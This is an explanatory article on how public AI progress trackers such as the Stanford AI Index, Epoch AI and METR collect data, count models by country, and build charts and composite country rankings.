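# Public dashboards and trackers of AI progress and how they are made

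## What AI progress trackers are and who runs them

An AI progress tracker is a recurring public report, database or dashboard that charts how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. Some trackers follow what AI systems can do. Others follow what goes into building them, chiefly computing power and money, or how they affect offices, schools and labour markets. The five best known are the Stanford AI Index, published by a university institute; the databases of Epoch AI, a research institute; the State of AI Report, published by a venture capitalist; the time-horizon chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; and the AI pages of Our World in Data, a website that mostly charts data collected by others.

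Many people who rely on a tracker know only its headline chart, the chart or number that other publications reproduce most often. METR's chart is the extreme case. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described techno-optimists who cite it as proof that machines will soon do most of what a skilled person does, and people worried about AI safety who cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. The chart plots performance on programming and AI research tasks, and doesn't estimate job losses or the chance of an AI takeover.

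### From raw data to a chart

Tracker makers go through roughly the same stages for every headline chart. They collect data, decide what counts, estimate what is missing, summarise the result in a chart, publish it, and later revise it. Deciding what counts and estimating what is missing take the most judgement and are the hardest stages to see in the finished chart.

Epoch AI's list of large AI models illustrates the early stages of building a tracker. According to Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the list as a chart of large-scale AI systems per year, Epoch's researchers searched model repositories and benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems used to score AI models). They also read company blog posts, press releases, scholarly papers and non-English media, with particular attention to Chinese sources.

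Epoch's threshold for including a model on the list is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The threshold is 10²³ FLOP, which would take a computer performing a trillion operations a second about 3,200 years.

Developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, so Epoch has to estimate it, which has become harder. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford's latest report, reports that the average score on an index of how openly the major AI companies describe their models fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that the most capable models are often among the least open. When a company releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") and run the model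 on their own hardware, so outsiders can at least count the parameters. With a closed model, they can only send it questions and read the answers. Epoch's researchers kept a separate table for models whose compute was plausible but unconfirmed, and they conceded that they may have missed secretive ones.

Most of these organisations publish their work in forms that are easy to copy. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) offers a spreadsheet file that Epoch updates daily and that anyone may reuse with credit. METR provides a version of its chart for embedding in other websites, with a short description and a link back for details. Copying can also separate a chart from its caveats.

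Revising a tracker can change old results as well as add new ones. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its first set of test tasks, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. It increased the number of long tasks (8 hours or more for a person) from 14 to 31, repaired or dropped tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and re-estimated its results for 14 models. The scores changed somewhat although the models were the same, so anyone who quotes such a score should also give the version.

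Saturation usually forces this kind of revision. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Lynch reports that AI agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% in 2026. That leaves fewer than 23 points for the test to register further improvement, however much better the next models are. METR's new tasks also neared saturation quickly. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already described the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated".

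### Doubling times, logarithmic axes and error bars

Trackers often summarize a trend as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double along a fitted exponential curve. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. That factor is 8 for a doubling time of 4 months and about 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months. Over three years, the factors are 512 and about 35.

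Two doubling times have circulated as descriptions of METR's chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the peer-reviewed paper behind it, gives about seven months for the period since 2019 and notes that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months and credits that figure to the original plot. A doubling time means little without the years it was fitted to. The choice of unit can also mislead. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, expressed the recent pace as tenfold growth per year, which sounds like a separate discovery but is the same as doubling about every 3.6 months.

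On an ordinary scale, growth at these rates would leave all the earlier models crowded together at the bottom of the chart. Chart makers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1 minute, 10 minutes and 100 minutes are evenly spaced. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line. Large errors also look small, because doubling a value moves it less than a third of the distance between 10 minutes and 100 minutes.

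A confidence interval is the range of values that a statistical method finds compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. Charts show it as a vertical bar through each point. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about thirteen times the bottom. At one doubling every four months, thirteenfold growth takes about fifteen months, so the uncertainty about this one model equals more than a year of progress. The interval also covers only random variation in the data, not the possibility that the tasks represent real work poorly.

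### The five trackers

The **Stanford AI Index**, the oldest of the five, has tracked the field since 2017. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now produces it under a steering committee of academics and industry experts, and the idea came from a longer-running Stanford project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, according to the preface of HAI's *AI Index report*. The ninth edition appeared in April 2026. The index covers a wider range of subjects than any other tracker, from benchmark scores and patents to opinion surveys, water use and the job prospects of young programmers, so it puts figures of very different quality side by side.

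Lynch's summary has two examples of the problem. It gives the emissions from training Grok 4 as 72,816 tons of CO2 equivalent, five digits for an estimate. It also puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That ratio of 23 to 1 is far easier to quote than Lynch's caveat that the comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because much of the money there comes through state funds.

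**Epoch AI**, founded in 2022, is a research institute that studies the trajectory of AI and mainly produces data. Its public data hub opened with two collections, one of over 800 historically significant models and one of over 180 large-scale models. Epoch said at the time that policymakers and journalists, among others, already relied on its figures. The database has since grown to over 2,000 models, including many that belong to neither collection and that staff found during other research. For each model, Epoch records what it can find or estimate about training compute, training data size, parameter count and hardware.

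Epoch also publishes benchmark results and combines them into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index, and that METR used it to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving. Some of the data Epoch displays comes from other organizations, such as METR's numbers in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

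The **State of AI Report** is closer to an annual essay with charts. Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies through his firm Air Street Capital, publishes it as a long slide deck, and the 2026 edition is the ninth. Benaich (2026) says in *State of AI Report 2026* that much of the work goes into deciding what deserves the reader's attention and checking what the evidence supports. Few of the measurements are his own. The 2026 edition takes its model rankings from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the preference-voting site Arena, its price trend from Epoch AI, and its figure for AI-led research from Anthropic's internal index.

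Benaich adds selection, opinion and a set of predictions that he grades a year later. He has also invested in some of the companies he writes about, such as Wayve, Odyssey and Profluent in the 2026 edition. To his credit, he discloses this in the text, but his investments could still affect which stories he chooses.

**METR** (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do without human help, with a focus on the dangers. It first published its chart in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The chart plots each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times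 faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also explains that the human times come from someone new to the project, more like a newly hired contractor than an experienced employee. METR adds new points when it has the capacity, and it warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), uses a new task suite, TH2, which adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

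Unlike the other four, METR also works inside the companies whose products it measures. METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For a separate study published in November 2026, four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the result, and that critics doubt whether a group that needs a company's cooperation can act as a check on it. This objection is strong for studies of unreleased models but probably weaker for the time-horizon chart, which covers public models that METR can test without special permission.

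**Our World in Data** publishes charts for a general audience on many subjects, including poverty, climate and AI. It has ties to the Oxford Martin School and the nonprofit Global Change Data Lab. Most of its AI data comes from other organizations, including Epoch AI, and each chart names its source. Our World in Data's *Artificial Intelligence* says that a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers currently decides how the technology develops, and that the editors want to involve the rest of society.

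Our World in Data lists two charts titled "Annual private investment in artificial intelligence", one with data from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the other with data from the analytics company NetBase Quid. For its chart *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, Our World in Data took the world figure directly from a Microsoft report, so the chart's accuracy depends on Microsoft's method. The editors note that a simple average of the country values would not reproduce the world figure, because Microsoft used regional estimates for some countries.

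| Tracker | Publisher | First year | Rhythm | Main object measured | Best-known chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Stanford HAI | 2017 | Annual | The whole field: research, performance, investment, public opinion | AI investment and model performance, United States against China |
| Epoch AI data hub | Epoch AI | 2022 (institute) | Continuous; model file refreshed daily | AI models and their training compute | Training compute of notable models over time |
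| State of AI Report | Nathan Benaich, Air Street Capital | 2018 | Annual | Selected developments in research, industry, politics and safety | No single chart; best known for its graded predictions |
| Time-horizon chart | METR | 2025 (chart) | Irregular | Length of tasks that AI agents can complete | 50% time horizon by model release date |
| AI topic page | Our World in Data | 2023 (page) | Varies by chart | Other organisations' data on AI | Redrawn versions of Epoch AI's compute charts |

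## Which AI models are counted, and for which country

Each year the Stanford AI Index ranks countries by how many notable AI models they produced in the previous year. Stanford takes the list of models from Epoch AI and reports totals by country and by company. The ranking depends on which models Epoch considers notable and which country gets credit for each, and both decisions involve a good deal of judgment.

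### How a model gets onto Epoch's list

Epoch AI's staff look for candidate models in literature reviews, the bibliographies of notable papers, highly cited conference papers, older datasets and suggestions from contributors. Epoch AI also runs a weekly automated web search for new releases. It aims to add major models within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months, according to *Inclusion*, its rules for the database.

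To enter the database, a model needs reliable documentation that it exists and is relevant to machine learning. It must also include a component that learns, and someone must have trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, has no paper of its own but is included because other sources confirm it. The database excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of system because the work never produced a trained model.

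By June 13, 2026, the database held 3,545 models. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and only 215 entries date from before 2010. Epoch thinks the database probably misses more models in specialized fields such as audio generation.

Epoch then marks some of these models as notable. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained so far, whichever is greater;
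- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- comparable notability of some other kind, at the discretion of Epoch's staff.

Epoch's main database page still gives the citation threshold as 1,000. The detailed rules are probably newer, but Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose last entry dates from July 2025, does not mention a change. The difference hardly affects the annual ranking, since few models collect even 1,000 citations in their first months. It matters more for older years. A 2019 model that has 2,000 citations and meets no other notability criterion would qualify only under the 1,000-citation threshold.

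The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model, and the $1 million minimum applies only while that model costs less than $100 million. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at about $191 million, which would raise the threshold to $1.9 million. Like training compute, the cost is often an estimate.

A model is state of the art if it was probably the best in existence at the time for "a task of genuine interest". Epoch recognizes a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. The staff can also accept other evidence. For GraphCast, a weather model, they accepted its developers' comparison with other models on a weather database that isn't itself a benchmark.

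Epoch uses two further labels, both based on training compute. A frontier model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models. The large-scale label has a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which more and more models pass as computing gets cheaper. A small model can be notable without being large-scale or frontier. *The Global Large-Scale AI Model Analysis 2024*, Bong's study for a South Korean software policy institute, used Epoch's data to count each country's large-scale models. Such a ranking can differ from Stanford's even if both are correct.

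### How a model gets a country

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) credits a model to a country when at least one person who wrote the paper presenting it works at an institution there. If a company in California and a university in Toronto build a model together, the United States and Canada each get a full point, regardless of who did most of the work. Country totals can therefore add up to more than the number of models. In the 2024 edition, the sector chart shows 89 notable models for 2023, but the ten countries in the country chart total 109 points, so at least 20 of those points are duplicates.

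The rule depends on having a paper with named authors. Companies now release many models with only a blog post or a report signed by the company, and Stanford's footnote doesn't cover how those are handled.

Multinational companies are also hard to assign to one country. The 2024 edition refers to an institution as "based" in a country in one place and "headquartered" there in another. A paper by a Google researcher in Zurich counts for the United States under the "headquartered" wording but could count for Switzerland under the "based" wording.

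Google DeepMind is the most important such case, because it is based in London but has an American owner. The 2026 edition counts DeepMind's research under Google in its company totals. Google has 14 notable models for 2025 and the United Kingdom has one, so nearly all of Google's models must have been counted as non-British, although many DeepMind researchers work in London.

Stanford's 2024 edition treated DeepMind differently in a separate ranking of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. That ranking listed DeepMind, with 15 models since 2019, separately from Google, with 40. The United Kingdom had 21 over the same period, which is hard to explain unless the ranking counted DeepMind's models as British.

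### An example with eight models

Suppose eight models came out in one year, from developers in three invented countries called A, B and C. Model 2 is a joint project between a company in A and a university in B. Model 3 comes from a laboratory in B that belongs to a company in A. Models 6, 7 and 8 are smaller versions of model 5.

| Model | Developer's headquarters | Where the authors work | Notable | Frontier |
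|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A | A and B | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A | B | Yes | No |
| 4 | B | B | Yes | No |
| 5 | C | C | Yes | No |
| 6 | C | C | No | No |
| 7 | C | C | No | No |
| 8 | C | C | No | No |

Under a headquarters rule, each model counts once, for the country where its main developer has its headquarters. Under an author rule, each model counts for every country where at least one author works.

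| Models counted | Headquarters rule | Author rule |
|---|---|---|
| All eight releases | C 4, A 3, B 1 | C 4, B 3, A 2 |
| Notable only | A 3, B 1, C 1 | B 3, A 2, C 1 |
| Frontier only | A 2, B 0, C 0 | A 2, B 1, C 0 |

Each country leads under at least one way of counting. C leads when every release counts, because one of its developers published four versions of the same model. A leads among frontier models. B leads among notable models under the author rule, because its researchers worked on three of them, including one that belongs entirely to a company in A.

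The ranking can also change after publication, even if nobody releases a new model. If Epoch's staff learn months later that models 7 and 8 each led a recognized benchmark, C's notable total rises from one to three, and C then ties for first place under both rules.

Two lists in the 2024 edition of the AI Index also put France and the United Kingdom in opposite order for 2023. On the list of notable models, France came third with eight and the United Kingdom had four. On the list of foundation models, the United Kingdom had eight and France had one.

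### The published counts

The table gives the notable-model counts from the last three editions. Each edition covers models from the previous calendar year. The figures for the 2025 edition come from The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline*.

| Edition | Models from | United States | China | Next highest | South Korea | Leading companies |
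|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 61 | 15 | France, 8 | 0 | None given for notable models |
| 2025 | 2024 | 40 | 15 | France, 3 | 1 | Google 7, OpenAI 7, Alibaba 6 |
| 2026, first version | 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea, 5 | 5 | OpenAI 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 |
| 2026, revised | 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea, 8 | 8 | OpenAI 20, Google 14, Alibaba 11 |

Sources give China 30, 31 or 35 models for 2025. The first version of Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter, *Research and Development*, gave 30, using a copy of Epoch's data from February 12, 2026. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* gave 31. It probably added Hong Kong's one model to China's total, since Stanford's chart listed Hong Kong separately and Data Party THU's summary has no entry for it.

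Stanford then replaced the chapter's data with a copy from April 22, 2026, which gives the United States 59, China 35 and South Korea 8. Stanford's web page for the chapter now shows the new American and Chinese figures too, so China's current figure is 35, while 30 was correct for the February data. In the revised section on notable models, the only notice of the change is the new date in a footnote.

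The revision seems to have done more than add missing models. The total for 2025 rose by seven, from 95 to 102, but the points for the United States, China, South Korea and Singapore together rose by 18. Joint projects could account for part of the difference. However, the first version's country chart had only 89 points for 95 models, so at least six models were missing from it. Some may have come from countries that Stanford left off the chart. Somebody probably also filled in or changed the countries of models already on the list.

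Comparing one edition with the next is even riskier, because Epoch may have added models for past years in between. China's count doubled from 15 in the 2025 edition to 30 in the first version of the 2026 edition, even though Stanford wrote in the 2026 edition that releases had fallen in every major region. If that was true of the February data, Epoch must by then have had more than 30 Chinese models for 2024, up from the 15 Stanford had published a year earlier. The American total for 2024 must also have risen, from 40 to more than 50.

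A year's count can keep changing long after the year ends, as models are added late. Stanford counted 89 notable models for 2023 in its 2024 edition, but the 2026 edition's chart of how developers released their models includes 119 for the same year, a third more. Stanford warns in a footnote that Epoch keeps adding old and new models, so totals may not match those in the previous report. To compare years, a reader needs to take the whole series from one edition.

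### South Korea's objections

South Korean officials have disputed their country's count twice, in 2024 and in 2026. The 2024 dispute was about Stanford's foundation-model list, which had no South Korean entries. According to *Jungwoo Ha Naver Cloud AI Innovation Center Director* (Lee, 2024), a press report that survives as a blog repost, the science ministry rejected the finding and named models from Naver, LG and Samsung. Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI center at Naver's cloud company, complained that Stanford had left out Naver's HyperCLOVA even though its paper had nearly 100 citations.

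The omission came from Ecosystem Graphs, the community database that Stanford had helped to create and used as its source for foundation models, not from Epoch. Stanford acknowledged in a footnote that the database might underreport models from South Korea and China. The ministry therefore had a strong case that the country could have foundation models even if none were on the list. But Stanford does not appear to have corrected that edition. A copy of the report from May 2024 has the same 149 foundation models and the same footnote as the April one. The following year's research chapter covered only notable models.

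South Korea did no better on Epoch's notable list in 2024, and commentators sometimes confused the two lists. Kim wrote in *Where is our AI command center?* that South Korea had no foundation model and trailed the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Egypt was on the notable list but not on the foundation-model list. Kim, a computer scientist at the South Korean university KAIST, thought publicizing South Korean work, including in English, would help more than correcting foreign reports.

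Stanford published the new edition on April 13, 2026, and the ministry celebrated the same day, announcing that South Korea had come third with five models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026). Ten days later the ministry announced that the report had omitted some models, that the ministry had asked for further verification, and that the count would rise to eight, as it did in Stanford's revised edition.

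DigitalToday (2026) listed the models behind the new total: four from LG AI Research and one each from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) pointed out that all five developers in the government's program to build domestic foundation models now had at least one model on the list. The ministry took the correction as evidence that the world was recognizing South Korean AI. That reading is generous, because the ministry had requested the correction itself and its own program had supported the models. Still, the request probably made the list more complete, and South Korea would have been third even without it.

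### Missing models and multiple versions

The South Korean correction is some evidence that Epoch's search misses models from smaller countries or in languages other than English. Epoch's criteria could add to the problem, because citations and recognized benchmarks tend to favor work that circulates in English. But the April revision also added nine models to the American total, the largest increase of any country. The American total rose by 18% and the Chinese total by 17%, compared with 60% for South Korea. Epoch's list was incomplete for everyone, but a few missing models change a total of five much more than a total of fifty.

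Epoch invites anyone to suggest a missing model by email, so governments and companies that monitor the list can also get their models added sooner. This is a sensible way to improve a database, but it favors countries with a ministry that checks the results.

The count also depends on how often a developer releases new versions. Epoch prefers to include the version of a model that used the most compute, but it also includes other versions that are notable in their own right. By July 2025 its notable list had three of LG's Exaone models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI*. One was for reasoning, one was for analyzing pathology images, and one combined language generation with reasoning. They differ enough that counting them separately is defensible. But LG made four of the five models originally counted for South Korea, so the country's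 third place rested mostly on one company.

OpenAI released 20 notable models in 2025, or about one every 18 days. A model can qualify as notable by having more than a million users, and a company with a popular chatbot can reach that number almost immediately with each new model. A rival that released one much better model a year would add only one to the count. The count therefore gives some idea of how many significant models a country's developers released, but very little idea of how good those models were.

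The criteria also influence Stanford's finding that industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025. Academic institutions on their own produced two of the 102 notable models. Few universities can spend millions of dollars on training a model or attract a million monthly users, and new models haven't had time to accumulate citations, so universities mostly have to qualify through benchmark results. Industry's dominance is probably real, but a list with other criteria would show a different percentage.

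Epoch calls its list "non-exhaustive", and Stanford warns that the data are "not a census of all AI models". Stanford's 2024 edition suggested that the list could still reveal relative trends. This is reasonable for large differences, such as the American lead over France, but less so for small changes from year to year. In the first version of the 2026 edition, Stanford's chart of releases by type showed 98 notable models in 2024 and 95 in 2025, and the text described a decline. In the revised version the 2025 figure is 102, an increase, but the text still describes a decline.

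## Ranking countries by papers, patents, investment and combined scores

The Stanford AI Index compares countries by number of notable models, research papers, patents and private investment. The United States leads in notable models and investment, and China leads in papers and patents. Stanford also runs a separate tool that combines dozens of such measures into one score per country.

### What makes a paper an AI paper

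Stanford takes its data on papers from OpenAlex, a free database of more than 260 million research publications. A methodological note on the OECD's AI website, also titled *OpenAlex*, describes the database as the successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, a similar database.

To find AI papers, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) starts with everything that OpenAlex files under computer science, according to the report's appendix. A program called the CSO Classifier then compares each title and abstract with a list of about 15,000 computer science topics, 2,369 of which concern AI. The program looks for direct mentions of a topic, then for words with related meanings, and finally removes outliers and adds broader categories.

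Stanford doesn't count a medical study that uses a neural network to read X-rays if OpenAlex files the study under medicine. It also counts only English-language papers, which excludes research that Chinese scientists publish in Chinese.

Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of AI papers in 2024 to China, the largest share of any country, compared with 7.6% to India and 7.3% to the United States. Another 39.3% have no known country because the OpenAlex database lacks usable information about where the authors work. Stanford thinks a change in the database's coverage probably caused a jump in that figure. The American share of papers fell by three percentage points in the same year while the American share of citations hardly moved, so some of the missing American papers may have been counted as unknown.

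China would probably still lead with better data. To catch up, the United States would need more than a quarter of the papers whose country is unknown, even if China had none of them. India's lead over the United States is about a quarter of a percentage point, which is far too small to trust when the share of papers with an unknown country is 150 times as large.

Stanford has used OpenAlex only since 2025. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) records that it previously relied on CSET, the Georgetown research center, for both papers and patents. The database and classification method changed together, so readers can't extend a chart from the 2024 edition with figures from the 2026 one. The 2026 charts provide a series from a single source going back to 2013, but even its figures for past years may change because the topic list keeps growing. A January 2025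 version added more than 150 AI topics, which can also match papers from earlier years.

### Whole and fractional counting

Stanford credits a paper to every country where at least one author works, the same rule it uses for notable models. This is called whole counting. Under fractional counting, each paper is worth one point in total, and the countries share it, either by number of authors or equally. A paper with three American authors and one Chinese author gives these results:

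| Rule | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting by author | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by country | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Whole counting shows how many papers a country took part in. Fractional counting by author better estimates how much of the work its researchers did, but it assumes all authors contributed equally.

Choosing between whole counting and fractional counting by author can reverse a ranking. Suppose country X has one of the four authors on each of 100 papers, and country Y wrote 60 papers alone. X leads by 100 to 60 under whole counting, but Y leads by 60 to 25 under fractional counting. Stanford's use of whole counting therefore favors countries whose researchers often work with colleagues abroad. It also favors countries that share researchers, because an author with posts in two countries earns a full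 point for each.

Country counts overlap heavily among the most-cited papers. Stanford lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, and for 2024 the counts for the ten countries on its chart add up to 155. The United States has 46 and China 41, but the chart doesn't show how many of those papers had authors from both countries.

### Patents

Stanford now takes its patent data from PATSTAT Global, a European Patent Office database. It counts granted patents, not applications, and treats filings for the same invention in several countries as one. A patent qualifies if its title or abstract contains certain AI keywords, or if it has a classification code on Stanford's list. AI models suggested some of the keywords and codes, and machine translation turned foreign-language abstracts into English before the search.

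This is a broad definition. Denmark's AI patents, for example, are mostly about energy and wind power.

Each invention counts only for the country whose patent office first granted a patent for it, regardless of where the inventors are. If a South Korean company gets its first patent for an invention in the United States, the invention counts as American. The ranking therefore partly reflects where companies want legal protection.

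China accounted for 74.2% of the roughly 131,000 AI patents granted in 2024, and the United States for 12.1%. Stanford HAI contrasts that 12.1% with the United States' 52% share of forward citations, references to a patent in later patents. The comparison is lopsided because the citation figure covers patents granted from 2010 to 2024, while the 12.1% covers 2024 alone. The American share of grants was as high as 42.8% in 2015, and older patents have had more time to collect citations.

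A Stanford chart provides better evidence by comparing patents the same number of years after publication. After ten years, 19% of American patents have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese patents. But patents mostly cite others from their own country, and Stanford notes that researchers dispute how well citations measure importance.

The change of source probably had a large effect on the patent figures. Using CSET's data, which ran to 2023, Fattorini and colleagues found that China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States. In PATSTAT's data for 2024, China granted more than six times as many. The ratio is unlikely to have really doubled in one year, because patent grants worldwide rose by only 8.2% between 2023 and 2024, and Stanford describes the American decline since 2015 as steady.

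### Private investment

The investment figures come from the analytics company Quid. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* defines private investment as private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. That minimum applies to a company's total funding, so a small investment counts if the company has raised enough. In 2025 Quid recorded 5,505 investments, including 324 of undisclosed size.

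A few huge deals account for much of the American lead over China in investment in 2025 ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion). OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was more than three times the Chinese total, and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September also exceeded it. The American lead in newly funded companies was about 12 to 1 (1,953 against 161).

The figures seem to show how much investment goes to companies in each country, though Lynch describes them as what each country spends on AI. Japanese or Emirati money that goes to a company in California would then count as American investment.

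Stanford's figures for private investment exclude several large sources of money. Stanford counts acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings separately. The figures also exclude what established companies spend from their own revenue, although Google alone reported more than $150 billion in capital spending in 2025. For China, the most important omission is state money. Chinese authorities invest through government guidance funds, which are supposed to earn a return and serve the state's priorities. Stanford cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

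That sum covers 24 years, so it can't be added directly to one year of private investment. Spread evenly, it comes to about $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to China's total for 2025 would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 23 to about 14. But the yearly average is probably too low for recent years, since AI companies attracted much less money in 2000.

A comparison over a longer period is fairer. Since 2013, private investment has totaled $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. Adding all $184 billion of state money to China's total would lower the ratio to 2.4 to 1. This probably overcorrects, because some of the state money predates 2013, some may already be in Quid's figures, and American public funding is left out. The United States leads in all of these comparisons, but 23 to 1 is the largest ratio.

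In its article on the report, Quartz turned Stanford's "likely understate" into "significantly understates", which is plausible but a stronger claim.

### Stanford's combined score

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks 36 countries by their level of AI activity, development and impact. The 2024 version has 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. Research and development has 13 indicators, while diversity has only one, a measure of gender balance from LinkedIn data.

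Fattorini and colleagues first convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

scaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The leading country always gets 100 and the last gets 0. A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and the total is the weighted average of the pillars. If a country has no data for an indicator, it gets the median of the other countries, which helps a country whose real value is below the median. The formula in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) had three pillars and averaged only the indicators available for each country.

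Four senior members of the AI Index team each rated the pillars and indicators from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median ratings as its default weights. The ratings reflect data quality as well as importance. The four considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries poorly.

The way indicators are scaled affects a combined score as much as the way they are weighted. When one country is far ahead on an indicator, the others score near zero. With the 2025 investment figures, China would score about 4 out of 100 and the United Kingdom about 2, so doubling its AI investment would gain the United Kingdom only two points on that indicator. If the indicator for having a national AI strategy is a simple yes or no, publishing one would raise a country's score on it from 0 to 100.

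Some indicators are also doubtful measures of vibrancy. The tool counts AI-related laws regardless of their content, so a law that restricts AI raises a country's score as much as one that funds research. Other indicators are rates rather than totals, even in the ranking that isn't adjusted for population, which is how Luxembourg came third in the 2023 economic sub-index with 26.25 points, just behind China with 27.09.

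In the overall ranking for 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17, the United Kingdom 27.21 and fourth-placed India 25.54. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes the next release, which added data for 2024 and changed the indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reported that India had climbed from seventh place to third, with 21.59 points. Compared with the previous release, India had moved up only one place, and its score had fallen by about four points. The seventh place probably comes from recalculating the earlier year with the new indicators.

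### How weights reverse an order

A small example shows how much the weights in such a ranking can matter. It ranks three countries on two indicators, private investment in 2025 and share of AI papers in 2024, each scaled as in Stanford's formula.

| Country | Investment | Papers | Total if investment counts 75% | Total with equal weights | Total if papers count 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 0 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
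| China | 3.0 | 100 | 27.2 | 51.5 | 75.7 |
| India | 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The United States leads if investment makes up 51% or more of the combined score, and China leads otherwise. Someone who preferred either result could produce it with weights that look reasonable.

The order can also change even if the weights stay equal. The United States gets 0 for papers only because it has the smallest share of the three countries. Adding a fourth country with no papers and no investment would raise the American paper score to 41. The United States would then beat China by 70.5 to 52.2, although neither country had changed. This is less of a problem with 36 countries, because some of them are already close to zero on most totals.

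### The dispute over combined scores

The makers defend the index mainly by noting that users can change the weights. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, Vanessa Parli, the institute's director of research, says no other national AI index allows this. Fattorini and colleagues add that all the data are public and that a single index makes many confusing indicators easier to use.

Stanford's paper contrasts its tool with the Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media started. By the paper's count, that index covers 83 countries with 122 indicators of implementation, innovation and investment, and its data aren't all public. Because the index includes general measures such as total public spending on research, a country with strong science but little AI activity should do better in Tortoise's ranking than in Stanford's. Stanford's narrower focus makes more sense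 for measuring AI activity, while Tortoise's broader one could be a better guide to a country's potential.

Critics of composite indicators object to both the weighting and the averaging, according to a review by Greco and colleagues that the Stanford team cites. Averaging allows a high score in one area to offset a very low one in another, so two countries with the same total can have little in common. Adjustable weights don't solve this, and they don't change the choice of indicators, the scaling or the filled-in medians. News reports also usually quote the default ranking. Aigazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*, for example, led with the default scores.

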